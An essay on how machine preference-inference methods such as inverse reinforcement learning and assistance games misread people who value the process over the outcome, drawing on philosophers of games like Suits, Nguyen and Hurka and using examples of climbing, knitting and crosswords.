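# Inferring what people want when they value the process more than the outcome

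## How machines infer what people want, and why deliberate inefficiency is a problem

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists have long applied it to choices such as which car to buy, and computer scientists now use it to build software and robots that can help people without an instruction for every step. The usual methods work well when people take the shortest way to what they want, but much less well when they take a longer way on purpose.

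Suppose a person is walking up a mountain beside a working gondola. They can afford the ride, and it ends at the same viewing platform as the path. An assistant on their phone, with access to maps, tickets and weather reports, has to choose whether to offer to buy a gondola ticket, warn of rain at noon, or stay silent. A walker who wants to be at the top looks the same from outside as one who wants to climb the mountain, but the ticket would be a great help to the first and useless to the second, who would find repeated offers a nuisance.

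Mountaineers in one interview study drew their satisfaction mainly from preparing, managing danger and belonging to a community of climbers, and less from reaching the summit, according to *Why do consumers risk their lives to climb mountains*, a summary by the Walton College of Business. These climbers accept a serious risk of death, so the finding may not apply to someone on an afternoon walk. But their motives raise a more general problem, which the economist George Loewenstein discusses in *Because It Is There: The Challenge of Mountaineering… for Utility Theory* (1999).

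### States, actions and rewards

A decision problem is usually described in terms of states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where the walker is, what time it is and how tired their legs are. An action is something the person can do in that state, such as following the path or boarding the gondola. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, based on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, to represent what the person wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

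Together these parts make up a Markov decision process, usually with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

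A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans use the example of an expert driver, whose trajectory records where the car was at each moment and what the driver did with the steering wheel and the brake. The walker and the gondola passenger end in the same place, so a reward function that depends only on the final location gives their trajectories the same value. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, instead defines an agent's utility over the whole trajectory, so the two ways up the mountain can have different values.

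### From behaviour back to rewards

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This is useful because many reward functions are hard to write by hand, even for tasks that people can demonstrate to a robot, such as scrambling an egg well.

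The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe how Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

However, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust's trivial example is to set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, which fits the behaviour perfectly but explains nothing. To get a single answer, the researcher has to add assumptions, for instance that the reward depends on a short list of features, or that one action in each state has a known reward. The resulting reward function can fit perfectly even if these assumptions are wrong. The error shows up when the environment changes, because reward functions that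 predict the same behaviour in the old environment can predict different behaviour in the new one. An offer of help is such a change, since it gives the person a new option.

Another assumption concerns mistakes. Real people do not always take the best option, so most methods use a noisy-choice model:

P(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(b))

Here a is an available option, P(a) is the probability that the person picks it, and U(a) is its utility, which in a Markov decision process means the total reward the person can expect after taking it. The denominator sums over every available option b so that the probabilities add up to 1. P(a) is therefore proportional to exp(β · U(a)), where exp is the exponential function. The rationality parameter β, which is zero or positive, sets how closely choice follows utility. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain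 to pick the best option. With two options whose utilities differ by 1, the better one has a probability of about 73 percent when β is 1 and about 88 percent when β is 2.

An observer can then use Bayes' rule to run the formula backwards. The probability of a goal given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given the goal, multiplied by the goal's prior probability. Psychologists call this inverse planning. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an animated kitchen in which a robot and a cube of cheese move over a grid. Each may have a favourite tile. Standing on that tile earns a fixed reward, and every move carries a small penalty. The observer updates the probability of each possible goal after every move, so a character that heads straight for the green tile soon appears to want it.

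The noise can be interpreted in different ways. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute it to factors that the person knows about but the observer cannot see. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an early and influential version of the method, attributes it to error. Both interpretations lead to a formula of the same shape, but the difference matters for the walker, who has a hidden reason for passing up the gondola on the economists' interpretation and has made a mistake on the other.

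### Reward models and assistance games

Chatbot developers rely on a related tool called a reward model, a learned function that takes an AI system's output, such as an answer to a question, and returns a score. They usually train it on human comparisons of answers and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This procedure relies on what people say about the system's output, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses what people do. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that a misleading answer can fool the raters and that the training gives the system little reason to ask what the user wants.

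An assistance game is a different approach, in which a machine acts for a person whose reward function it does not know. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and has to learn more by watching or interacting. If the robot learns that the human wants coffee in the morning, its aim is for the human to get coffee, not to get coffee for itself. In a later version, from *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees how much reward each round brought but never sees θ, so it cannot work out what a different action would have earned.

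Laidlaw and colleagues built a large assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The human has a particular house in mind, and the assistant has to guess it from the human's moves. Correctly placing or removing a block earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. With a simulated human, the assistant cut the number of building actions the human took from about 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from about 71 to 80 percent. Real participants also needed fewer actions. This is convincing evidence that the assistant can guess the house. But a block earns the same point whoever places it, and many people open Minecraft because they want to place the blocks. The general definition of an assistance game lists the human's action and the robot's action separately, so the reward could depend on who did the work, but in this game it does not.

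### Effort as a cost

Methods that learn from behaviour usually assume that people want results and want to avoid effort, so they treat an inefficient route towards a goal as evidence that the person has some other goal. Reward models differ slightly, because a score for a finished answer leaves out the user's effort altogether. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour to be optimal in the sense that it "accomplishes a given task efficiently". In computer vision, *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) recommends assuming that people in a video mostly make near-optimal choices to minimise the cost of their tasks. In psychology, the model in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) defines the utility of an action as its reward minus effort and discomfort.

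The assumption is sensible, and people seem to make it themselves from a very early age. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that children and adults understand others as weighing rewards against costs. In one of their experiments, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally close, but cookies when the cookies were closer. The children concluded that the puppet preferred crackers. It had chosen each snack once, so they must have taken the distance into account. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* reviews research in which ten-month-old infants judge how much an agent values a goal by how steep a hill it will climb to get there. When someone takes a detour for no visible reason, infants infer a hidden obstacle. *AGENT* (2021), a test of whether machines can reason about people in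 this way, includes that inference among its tasks. In the mountain example, an observer who made the same inference would guess that the gondola was out of order.

Such guesses are right for most of what people do in a day. A commuter who walks around a building usually does so because they cannot walk through it. The opposite assumption, that people enjoy whatever they spend their time on, can be badly wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that this person loves boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99 percent of the time but be quite mistaken about what they value.

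But Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person who departs from the efficient pattern. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a standard model, which treats her as choosing optimally apart from random noise, assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she wrote it, the model's estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed her whole record to noise. A second model, which allowed for people's tendency to give too much weight to immediate unpleasantness, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Unlike the walker, Alice is a procrastinator, but the standard model allowed only two explanations for her delay, indifference and randomness, and neither was true.

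The mathematics doesn't require effort to count against an action. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say that actions can be rewarding in themselves and outcomes can be costly. They treat costly actions and rewarding outcomes as the default, which an observer can give up when it fails to explain what someone does. This seems right to me as a description of people. A machine that treats effort as a cost only by default can learn from enough evidence that the walker likes the climb, but a machine whose designer has fixed effort as a cost in the formula can't learn this however long it watches.

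### Process value

Process value is the value a person places on how they reach an end, beyond the value of the end itself. In an outcome-only model of a person, only results have value, and effort is only a cost. Such a model cannot represent the process value that climbing has for the walker who wants to climb the mountain.

People seem to care about more than results when they decide what to hand over to machines. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, from booking travel to creative work. In about 41 percent of the answers, people wanted the AI to do a lot or all of the task, and in 16 percent they wanted it to do none. People who worried that automating a task would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it automated, but the effect was small. Each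 extra point of worry went with a drop of about 0.08 in desired automation on a five-point scale, while each extra point of trust in the AI went with a rise of 0.47. The tasks were mostly errands, health, money and work, where process value is probably not at its strongest.

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to play a manager who assigns projects either to an AI or to a human worker. Participants did not always choose the more accurate of the two, as a manager who cared only about results would. In the first experiment, about 3.5 points of enjoyment for the worker made up for one point of accuracy. In the second, it took about 3 points when the stakes were low and about 6 when they were high. The projects were imaginary, and the enjoyment was someone else's. Enjoyment also differs somewhat from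 process value, since a climber can be miserable for most of an ascent and still want to make it themselves.

People are sometimes deliberately inefficient for reasons other than valuing the process. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that someone teaching a robot to make coffee will go slowly and stop to explain where the spare supplies are. This is a poor way to make one cup, but the robot can then make the next one. Similarly, someone who walks up the mountain purely to get fit wants a result that the gondola does not provide. Many real walkers will have several of these motives at once.

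Process value matters most in games, sport, crafts, hobbies and puzzles. A knitter could buy the sweater, and anyone stuck on a crossword could look up the answer. Games are the clearest case because their rules forbid easier ways of reaching the goal. The philosopher Bernard Suits made accepting such rules part of his definition of playing a game.

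## What makes an activity a game: chosen obstacles and temporary goals

Bernard Suits developed his definition of game-playing in several papers and then in a book, *The Grasshopper* (1978). In the short version, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", though Suits (1973) calls this only approximately accurate in *The Elements of Sport*. The full version combines a goal, rules about how to reach it, and an attitude towards the rules, which concerns why the player accepts them. An onlooker can usually work out the goal and the rules by watching for a while, but the player's reasons for accepting the rules are much harder to learn that way.

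### The goal and the rules

In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) starts from work, which he calls a technical activity, where a person looks for the most efficient available way to reach a goal. Most preference inference methods treat whatever people do as technical activity. Games seem to be the opposite. A runner goes all the way round a track to reach a finish line that is a short walk across the grass, so perhaps playing a game just means choosing inefficient means on purpose.

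Suits rejects this suggestion, because good players are not inefficient. A golfer aims to get the ball into the holes in as few strokes as possible, and a stroke is a swing with a club. Given that aim, the golfer is not passing up any faster method, and playing sloppily would not make golf more of a game.

Suits resolves this by separating the goals that players have. A long-distance runner may want to take part in the race, to win it, or to cross the finish line ahead of the others. These goals are distinct, because a runner who cuts across the infield can cross the line first without winning, and a runner can take part fully and come last. Suits calls crossing the line first the prelusory goal, from *ludus*, the Latin for game. Someone could describe this kind of goal without knowing the rules, like a ball in a hole in golf or a person on a summit in mountaineering. Winning is the lusory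 goal, which makes sense only within the game. Taking part is something a person may want from life, as they may want wealth or security, and is not strictly a goal of the game.

So the golfer is efficient at winning but very inefficient at getting balls into holes. Whether someone seems to be wasting effort depends on which goal the observer measures against. An outcome-only model will usually start from the prelusory goal, here the ball in the hole, because anyone can see that result. Chess fits the scheme less neatly because its prelusory goal can't be described without the rules of the game. Suits takes that goal to be a position in which the opponent's king is immobilized, but only the rules of chess determine what counts as immobilized.

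Constitutive rules forbid the most efficient means to the prelusory goal. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, a 200-metre sprinter may not cut across the infield, and a mountaineer may not take a gondola or a helicopter to the top. Suits observes that the quickest way to keep a boxer down for a count of ten is to shoot him through the head. He distinguishes constitutive rules from rules of skill, such as keeping your eye on the ball, which a player can ignore and still be playing, though badly. Anyone who breaks a constitutive rule has stopped playing the game. Rules with a fixed penalty complicate this, since a hockey player may deliberately break one when the advantage is worth the penalty.

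Whoever invents a game has to decide how much to forbid. In his 1967 paper, Suits imagines a homing device that gives a golfer a hole in one every time, which would make golf dull. He also imagines a race that nobody could complete, because the rules keep the runners on the track but the finish line is somewhere off it.

### The lusory attitude

The lusory attitude is the player's knowing acceptance of the constitutive rules just so that the activity can take place. People also accept limits on their means for other reasons. An army may avoid nuclear weapons because of the consequences, and runners would stay off the infield if it were mined. But the infield is safe, and runners stay off it only because of a rule. Suits calls this the worst possible justification in ordinary life, but it is enough in a game because without the rule there would be no race.

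He illustrates it with two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C, where there is a good concert, but learns that a rule forbids him to go through B, the quickest way. He obeys reluctantly and asks Jones, who is making the same trip, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he is racing Robinson to C and wants to win without going through B. He has no particular interest in being at C. Smith and Jones make the same detour, and only their responses to the petition show that they want different things.

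Thomas Hurka's half of *Games and the Good* (2006), a two-part article by Hurka and Tasioulas, gives the plainer example of a farmer who harvests his crop by hand only because he can't afford a mechanical harvester. Like the golfer, he pursues his goal by less than the most efficient means, but he isn't playing a game, because he regrets having to work this way. A second farmer might own a harvester but still cut his crop by hand because he likes to. Someone watching the two men work might see no difference, and a method that learns only from their movements would have to draw the same conclusion about both.

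Offering the machine would probably distinguish them. Suits makes a similar point in the 1967 paper, where a friend in a helicopter offers a lift to a person walking through a labyrinth. The walker accepts if they only want to be outside, but declines if they want to find their way out through the labyrinth.

But turning down a quicker way doesn't prove that someone has the lusory attitude either, so an observer also needs to know why they refused. Suits imagines a man who could save a sleeping colleague, Professor Snooze, by shooting the murderer who is approaching. The man believes that killing is always wrong, so he tries to wrestle the weapon away, and fails. He refused the most efficient means for a moral reason, not to make an activity possible. If he had refused just to see whether he could save Snooze without killing anyone, he would have been playing a game. Similarly, the first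 farmer might turn down a free harvester because he distrusts the neighbour who offers it.

### Triflers, cheats and spoilsports

Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* quotes a passage from Suits's *The Grasshopper* on three kinds of people who take part in a game without properly playing it. Triflers recognize the rules but not the goal, cheats recognize the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports recognize neither. Triflers and cheats still respect what Suits calls the institution of the game, which includes the players, the spectators and the track, but spoilsports do not.

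*Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency* (Millgram, 2023) describes a chess player who arranges pawns and rooks in a pattern because it looks pretty, with no thought of winning. This player is a trifler. Every move is legal, so an onlooker could easily mistake the trifler for a weak player. A golfer who kicks the ball into the cup is a cheat, and someone who tips over the chessboard is a spoilsport.

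A model that assumes people care only about outcomes describes cheats rather well. A golfer who kicks the ball wants it in the hole, or wants the trophy, and takes the shortest way. Suits says that a poker player who cheats to get the pot has changed his goal from winning the game to gaining money. An assistant that gives a crossword solver the answer as soon as they hesitate likewise treats the solver as someone who wants the squares filled and does not care how.

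### Playing to win and playing for the struggle

A person can have the lusory attitude without valuing the game itself. Hurka describes a pure professional golfer who plays only to make money. He has to play golf to earn anything, so he accepts the rules in order to play, and on Suits's definition he is playing a game. But he would presumably stay at home if someone paid him the same amount to do so. Suits's definition therefore identifies people who are playing a game, including some who place no process value on it.

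In *Games and the art of agency* (2019), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which a person plays for the sake of winning, from striving play, in which a person takes on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. Someone can do both at once, such as by playing poker for both the money and the joy of the contest.

Striving play reverses the usual order of means and ends. In technical activity, people take up the means because they want the end, whereas a striving player takes up the end because they want to go through the means. Nguyen insists that this distinction is separate from the one between intrinsic value, which something has for its own sake, and extrinsic value, which it has because of what it leads to. The two distinctions are easy to confuse, but his examples cover all four combinations.

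| | For its own sake | For what follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement play** | Playing simply to win | Playing poker for money |
| **Striving play** | Playing chess because the calculations are interesting | Running marathons for health |

The marathon runner shows that striving play is a slightly wider category than process value. She is a striving player because a taxi to the finish would be no use to her, but she ultimately wants a result, her health. She might stop running if a pill could give her the same benefit, whereas the chess player would have no interest in a pill. This difference doesn't matter when an assistant is deciding whether to offer a shortcut to the goal, such as the taxi, but it does matter when the assistant is deciding whether to suggest another way to get the same benefit.

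### Disposable ends

Nguyen calls the goal of a game a disposable end, meaning one that a player takes up for a while and then drops. He describes friends opening a new board game. They sort the tokens into piles without caring about any of them, and if the blue ones were lost they would use pennies instead. Then they read that whoever collects the most green tokens wins, and for the next couple of hours they may care intensely about collecting green tokens. When the game ends, they stop caring and sweep all the tokens into a bag.

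In a game where winning requires green tokens, every player has a disposable interest in the tokens, meaning they stop caring about them when the game ends. An achievement player wants the tokens because of a lasting interest in winning, whereas a striving player's interest in winning is also disposable.

This only works, on Nguyen's account, if the player puts the larger purpose out of mind and tries to win more or less wholeheartedly. A striving player who kept thinking that the point was to have a good struggle would have a reason, in any game without a time limit, to put off winning so that the struggle could continue. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who did something like this while beating his father at Monopoly. Whenever his father was about to lose, the boy gave him free cash in order to bankrupt him again. Nguyen thinks the boy had missed something essential about how games work,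 and that adults who reasoned like this would lose much of the pleasure of playing.

During the game, a fully absorbed striving player behaves just like an achievement player. Even a very good record of the striving player's moves will suggest to an observer that they want to win, which is true at the time but misleading about what they want from playing.

### Two arguments that striving play exists

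Nguyen's first argument that people really play this way comes from his racquetball games with his wife, which they took up for health and enjoyment. Suppose the two are evenly matched and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, since he would win more. Nguyen thinks it would be reasonable to refuse, because the games would become lopsided and stop being fun. But refusing is reasonable only if he wants something from the games other than winning.

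A sceptic could answer that Nguyen does want to win, but wants to keep the peace at home more. Nguyen himself says that it would be unpleasant if either of them consistently beat the other. *Games Unlike Life* (Nguyen, 2023) gives a later example that is harder to explain this way. Nguyen finds a strategy guide for a game that he plays regularly with the same people. If he reads it alone and hides it, he will win more often and everyone will have less fun. If they all read it, the game will become more complex and more enjoyable, so he has a good reason to share it. Concern for the others might explain why he does not read it in secret. It does not explain why he would rather that everyone read it than that nobody did, since his chances of winning are presumably about the same either way and the difference is in the quality of the struggle.

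The other argument in Nguyen's 2019 paper uses what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if you try to win, but the best part is when you fail. In Twister, players try to keep their balance as long as possible, and the funniest moment is when everyone collapses in a heap. In Bag On Your Head, everyone puts a paper grocery bag on their head and stumbles around trying to pull off other people's bags. Anyone who loses their bag is out. The last player left has won, but is still groping about an empty floor while the others try not to laugh. Falling over on purpose would ruin Twister, and so would caring only about winning. Nguyen concludes that stupid games make sense only if striving play is possible.

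This argument seems more convincing because people do play stupid games, whereas the racquetball example depends on agreeing that a refusal would be reasonable. It also shows how badly an observer could go wrong by treating wins as the benefit, since they would count the moment everyone was playing for as a failure.

### Does the definition cover every game?

Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as his example of a word with no single definition, because he thought games have no feature common to all of them, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. Hurka thinks Suits proved Wittgenstein wrong. He adds that a few counterexamples would not matter much if Suits's definition still picked out something unified and interesting. *On the Concept of a Game* replies that some games fail to meet Suits's conditions and some things that meet them are not games.

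Make-believe is the most obvious difficulty for Suits's definition of games. Players do not seem to face any obstacles in *Fiasco*, a role-playing game about telling a story together, or in *The Stanley Parable*, a computer game that consists entirely of narrative. Nguyen accepts such criticisms and gives up the claim that Suits defined games in general. He keeps the definition as a description of one kind of play, in which players take on challenges and obstacles, and recognizes imaginative play as at least one other kind.

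Some play has no set goal. Millgram compares the creative mode of Minecraft to virtual Lego, and points out that a child with Lego is playing with a toy, not a game. When somebody builds a Minecraft house for the pleasure of placing the blocks, no rule forbids an easier way and nobody wins. An inference method that recognized process value only in activities with Suits's three parts would miss the value this person places on building.

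Another complaint, which Mitchell attributes to the games scholar Rowan Tulloch, is that Suits thinks of rules only as restrictions. Tulloch argues that rules also produce actions and pleasures that would not otherwise exist. Mitchell answers that Suits knew this, since Suits calls the rules constitutive and says that accepting them makes the activity possible. Nguyen's examples include stealing a base, which nobody could do without the rules of baseball, and the video game *Portal*, which gives the player a gun that shoots the ends of a wormhole into the world. A list of forbidden actions would explain fairly completely how a climber differs from a gondola passenger, but it would explain baseball poorly.

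### How separate is the game from the rest of life?

Elisabeth Camp and Elijah Millgram have each offered a friendly criticism of Nguyen's picture of a player who seals off their ordinary concerns and pursues a temporary goal. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in “Games”*, first considers the simpler explanation that the striving player only pretends to want to win. A theatregoer's heart may race at a frightening scene, but they do not run out of the building, and some philosophers conclude that they are not really afraid. Similarly, a player may sweat over the green tokens but does nothing outside the game to get better at collecting them, so perhaps they do not really want to win.

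Camp thinks this argument ends in stalemate, because Nguyen and the pretence theorist agree about everything the player does and feels. If so, observing the player could not show which of them is right. An assistant would rarely need to know, because a gondola ticket would be equally useless to a climber who temporarily wants to reach the summit and one who only pretends to want it.

She has a more damaging objection to an assumption both sides share, that the game is sealed off from the player's life. In her experience this is relatively rare. Even skilled and engaged players keep noticing how their friends are feeling, and this affects which moves attract them. She hates Monopoly partly because playing it shows her that she can enjoy ruining people. Players who do become completely absorbed may have switched to achievement play without meaning to. On this view, a person's motives can change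 during a game, and it may sometimes be unclear which kind of play they are engaged in.

Nguyen replies that he only meant to show that complete absorption is possible. He adds that it is common at chess tournaments and the Olympics, where people come for intense play. For more sociable games he proposes a "flickering agent", a player who is absorbed in the game but occasionally looks up to check whether everyone is having a good time. If a friend is miserable, the player goes easier on them or stops playing.

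He also now thinks the barrier works mostly in one direction. Reasons from ordinary life can apply within the game and cancel it, but reasons from the game do not apply outside it. During a game he will happily wear down a friend by making the position as complicated as he can, but he would not tire the friend out beforehand by asking them to explain Hegel, even though that might help him win just as much. While plotting to wreck a friend's position in a board game, he fetched her some supports for her bad back. A tournament poker player who unsettles opponents away from the table is different, because an achievement player's interest in winning continues after the game.

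This account is better than the original, and it helps an observer because what people do before and after a game, such as whether they take lessons or whom they choose to play, reveals more about why they play than their moves do. But Camp's point about slipping is a reason not to rely too heavily on this evidence, since someone who turned down lessons in March may badly want to win by June. Both philosophers argue largely from their own experience of playing, so their exchange does not settle how often people play in each way.

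Millgram objects that games are too unlike life to teach us much about it. A game's goal does not change, and it limits what can be relevant. A chess player cannot suggest halfway through that weakening the king's armies would be enough, or object to moving a rook because castles are ugly leftovers of feudalism. In life, people have to work out what their goals should be, and almost anything may turn out to matter. For example, Millgram had good reasons for a trip abroad until the coronavirus epidemic put him in quarantine at his destination.

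Nguyen answers that players choose which games to play, and therefore which goals to take on. He separates the local goal, which the game sets, from the player's larger purpose in playing. Of several climbers attempting the same route at a gym, one may be training her footwork, another may like the graceful movement, another may be showing off to friends, and another may want to complete every climb in the building. A climber who came to train may find that she enjoys the graceful movement for its own sake and keep climbing for that reason. Millgram had partly anticipated this reply. He grants that choosing between games involves thinking about ends, but doubts that most players do much of it, just as most library users go straight to the book they want.

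Whether or not Nguyen's reply satisfies Millgram, the example of the climbers matters for preference inference. Anyone who knows the rules of climbing can tell what they are all trying to do on the wall, but can infer little from this about why they climb. A model that infers only this local goal will treat them all alike, even though the one who is training might welcome advice that would spoil the climb for someone who wants to work out the moves herself. A reward function can represent both the local goal and the larger purpose, but the purpose has to be inferred from something other than the climb.

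### Crafts and hobbies

A crossword fits Suits's definition almost perfectly. The prelusory goal is a grid with the right letters in it, the solver may not look up the answers, and most solvers accept this rule because without it there would be nothing to solve. The walker beside the gondola can fit the definition too, even without written rules. If they took the path for the sake of the climb, they have forbidden themselves the ride. Someone who took it for the pretty woods may care just as much about how they get to the top, but they are not playing a game, because the difficulty is incidental to them.

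Suits goes further in *The Grasshopper*. In the book's utopia, people can order houses by telepathy, but according to Hurka one of them decides to build by carpentry because it takes more skill. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes a stronger claim by the Grasshopper, the book's main character, that real carpenters are playing a game while they believe they are merely pursuing their trade. This is hard to reconcile with the 1973 definition, which requires players to accept the rules knowingly. It would also remove the difference between Hurka's farmer and someone who harvests by hand for fun. Huang and Ryall, in *On the Relationship between Philosophy and Game-Playing*, stay closer to the definition. They argue that most philosophy is a form of game-playing, but they make the lusory attitude the deciding factor, so carpentry can be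 a game for one person and only a job for another.

Knitting is a harder case than crosswords or carpentry in utopia. It has a clear goal, a sweater, and there is an easier way to get one, but the knitter usually does want the sweater. A sweater keeps someone warm for years, so it is not a disposable end like a pile of green tokens. Camp mentions knitting and cooking among the hobbies people take up for health or company, and says that temporary ends of this sort are not especially unusual. She reports that Nguyen finds striving play more distinctive because the temporary goal can conflict with the player's lasting ones, as when friends try to crush each other at cards so that they can enjoy each other's company. Knitting seldom involves such a conflict.

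The rules of a craft are also much vaguer than those of golf, which has a rule book that applies to everyone on the course. A knitter may buy ready-spun wool and follow somebody else's pattern without feeling that she has cheated, yet refuse to let a machine do the sleeves. Her neighbour may spin her own wool but not mind using a machine for the dull parts. They may not have thought about which kinds of help they would accept until someone offers.

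## What people value in doing it the hard way

Suppose six people are each halfway through knitting the same sweater, and none of them would swap it for a finished one. The first wants to manage something difficult. The second enjoys the moment when a tricky pattern comes together. The third wants to knit well by the standards good knitters share, and the fourth just wants to have made the sweater herself. The fifth finds the work absorbing after a day in the office, and the sixth is practising for a harder garment. The sixth wants a result, skill for later, much as the marathon runner wanted health, but she would turn down the finished sweater as firmly as the others. The six would differ much more in how they reacted to a hint, a better tool or a more demanding pattern.

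| What the person values | A hint | A better tool | A harder task | The finished product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | Takes a little away | Takes away whatever the tool does | Adds, while success is possible | Destroys the value |
| **The feel of acting well** | Can spoil the moment of solving | Adds if it makes the action smoother | Depends on the fit with ability | Destroys the value |
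| **Goods internal to a practice** | Adds if it teaches | Depends on the practice's standards | Adds as the person improves | Useful only as an example to study |
| **Authorship** | Usually harmless | Usually harmless | Makes little difference | Destroys the value |
| **Absorption** | Adds when the person is stuck | Usually adds | Adds when the person is bored | Ends the activity early |
| **Skill for later** | Adds if it leaves work to do | Adds if the tool will still be there | Usually adds | Useful only as an example to study |

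### Difficulty and achievement

Hurka argues, in his half of an article with Tasioulas, that difficult activities are good in themselves. One of his arguments starts from what people count as an achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't one, unless the person has a disability, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. Hurka thinks difficulty explains most of these differences.

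Hurka's other argument uses the experience machine, an imaginary device from the philosopher Robert Nozick that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants. Someone inside it may feel that they are climbing Everest when they are not. Nozick meant the example to show that pleasure is not the only good. Hurka thinks it also shows that being connected to reality is another good. One form of this connection is knowledge. The other is achievement, in which a person makes the world fit their goal by more than luck.

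Hurka offers a simple model for comparing achievements. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal they achieved as a means to it. A climb might have seven goals, with two small goals serving each of two intermediate ones, which in turn serve reaching the summit. The four small goals are worth 1 unit each, the two intermediate ones 3 each and the summit 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7. Hurka would add value for variety, for precision, and for goals that require a person to keep a lot in mind at once, such as all the pieces on a chessboard. These features also make an activity difficult, since a long chain of means and ends can fail at more points and takes more skill to manage.

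Hurka does not apply the model to offers of help, but it can easily be extended to them. A gondola passenger reaches the summit without any complex means and gets 1 unit. If an assistant takes over one of the small goals, such as finding the start of the path, the climber's own achievements are worth 14. If it takes over an intermediate goal and everything beneath it, they are worth 9. A climber who does everything alone but turns back just below the top gets 10, because an unachieved goal adds nothing. So even for someone who cares only about achievement, a little help could be worth accepting if they would otherwise fail to reach the summit.

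The model leaves out some kinds of difficulty. Weightlifters need brute strength as well as good technique, and Hurka admits he isn't sure why people admire strength in weightlifting but not the physical feats of a pie-eating contest. He is also arguing about what is good, whereas an assistant needs to know what a particular person wants. Someone who always knits plain scarves may be missing out on achievement in Hurka's sense, but they may not want a harder pattern.

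### The feel of acting well

Nguyen gives a different reason for taking on difficulty, which is the aesthetic experience of one's own agency. People can find beauty in their own deciding, solving and moving. He notes that dancing alone and rock climbing can both feel graceful, but the climber's movement is also elegant as a solution to the problem the rock presents. When a chess player escapes a trap with a move that also puts pressure on the opponent, spectators can admire the move, but only the player can feel that her abilities were just enough for the situation. Ordinary tasks rarely produce this feeling because they are often too hard or, like grading papers, too dull, but a game designer can aim for it.

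Hurka infers that difficulty is the point of games because their rules make them harder. Nguyen replies that the rules may make a game difficult for the sake of the experience, so an easier game can sometimes be better, for example by giving the player a sense of power and ease. If a solver wants an achievement, an assistant should choose the hardest crossword she can finish, but if she loves the feeling of answers falling into place, she might prefer an easier one.

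Hurka (*How Much Are Games Like Art?*, 2021) agrees that these experiences have value but doubts that they account for most of the value of playing. Skilled players often don't experience their own decisions. The American football player Gale Sayers said of his running, "I do things without thinking about them." A basketball player who paused to appreciate being at the limit of his abilities would probably miss the shot. Hurka also points out that a novice struggling up an easy climb has as much harmony between ability and challenge as an expert on a hard one. If this harmony were the main value of climbing, the novice would have no reason to improve.

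The point about attention is convincing for fast sports, but Hurka grants that climbing and many board games leave time to reflect, and the same is surely true of knitting and crosswords. His point about the novice is a stronger objection to Nguyen's account of what makes games valuable than to the same account of what people want, since many people do an easy crossword every morning with no plans to get better. For them, a hint can take away the moment they were looking forward to.

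### Goods internal to a practice

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a clever seven-year-old who wants candy but has no interest in chess. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy to play once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning. The adult plays so that winning is difficult but possible. A child who cares only about the candy has every reason to cheat if they can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually value what is particular to chess, such as its kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, at which point cheating would defeat only the child.

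Candy is an external good, which the child could get in other ways. Internal goods are available only through chess or something very like it, and MacIntyre holds that only people with experience of the practice can recognize them. This is a problem for preference inference. An assistant that watched or questioned the child in the first week would correctly conclude that the child wanted candy, and the most helpful response would be to hand it over. The child would then never discover the internal goods of chess.

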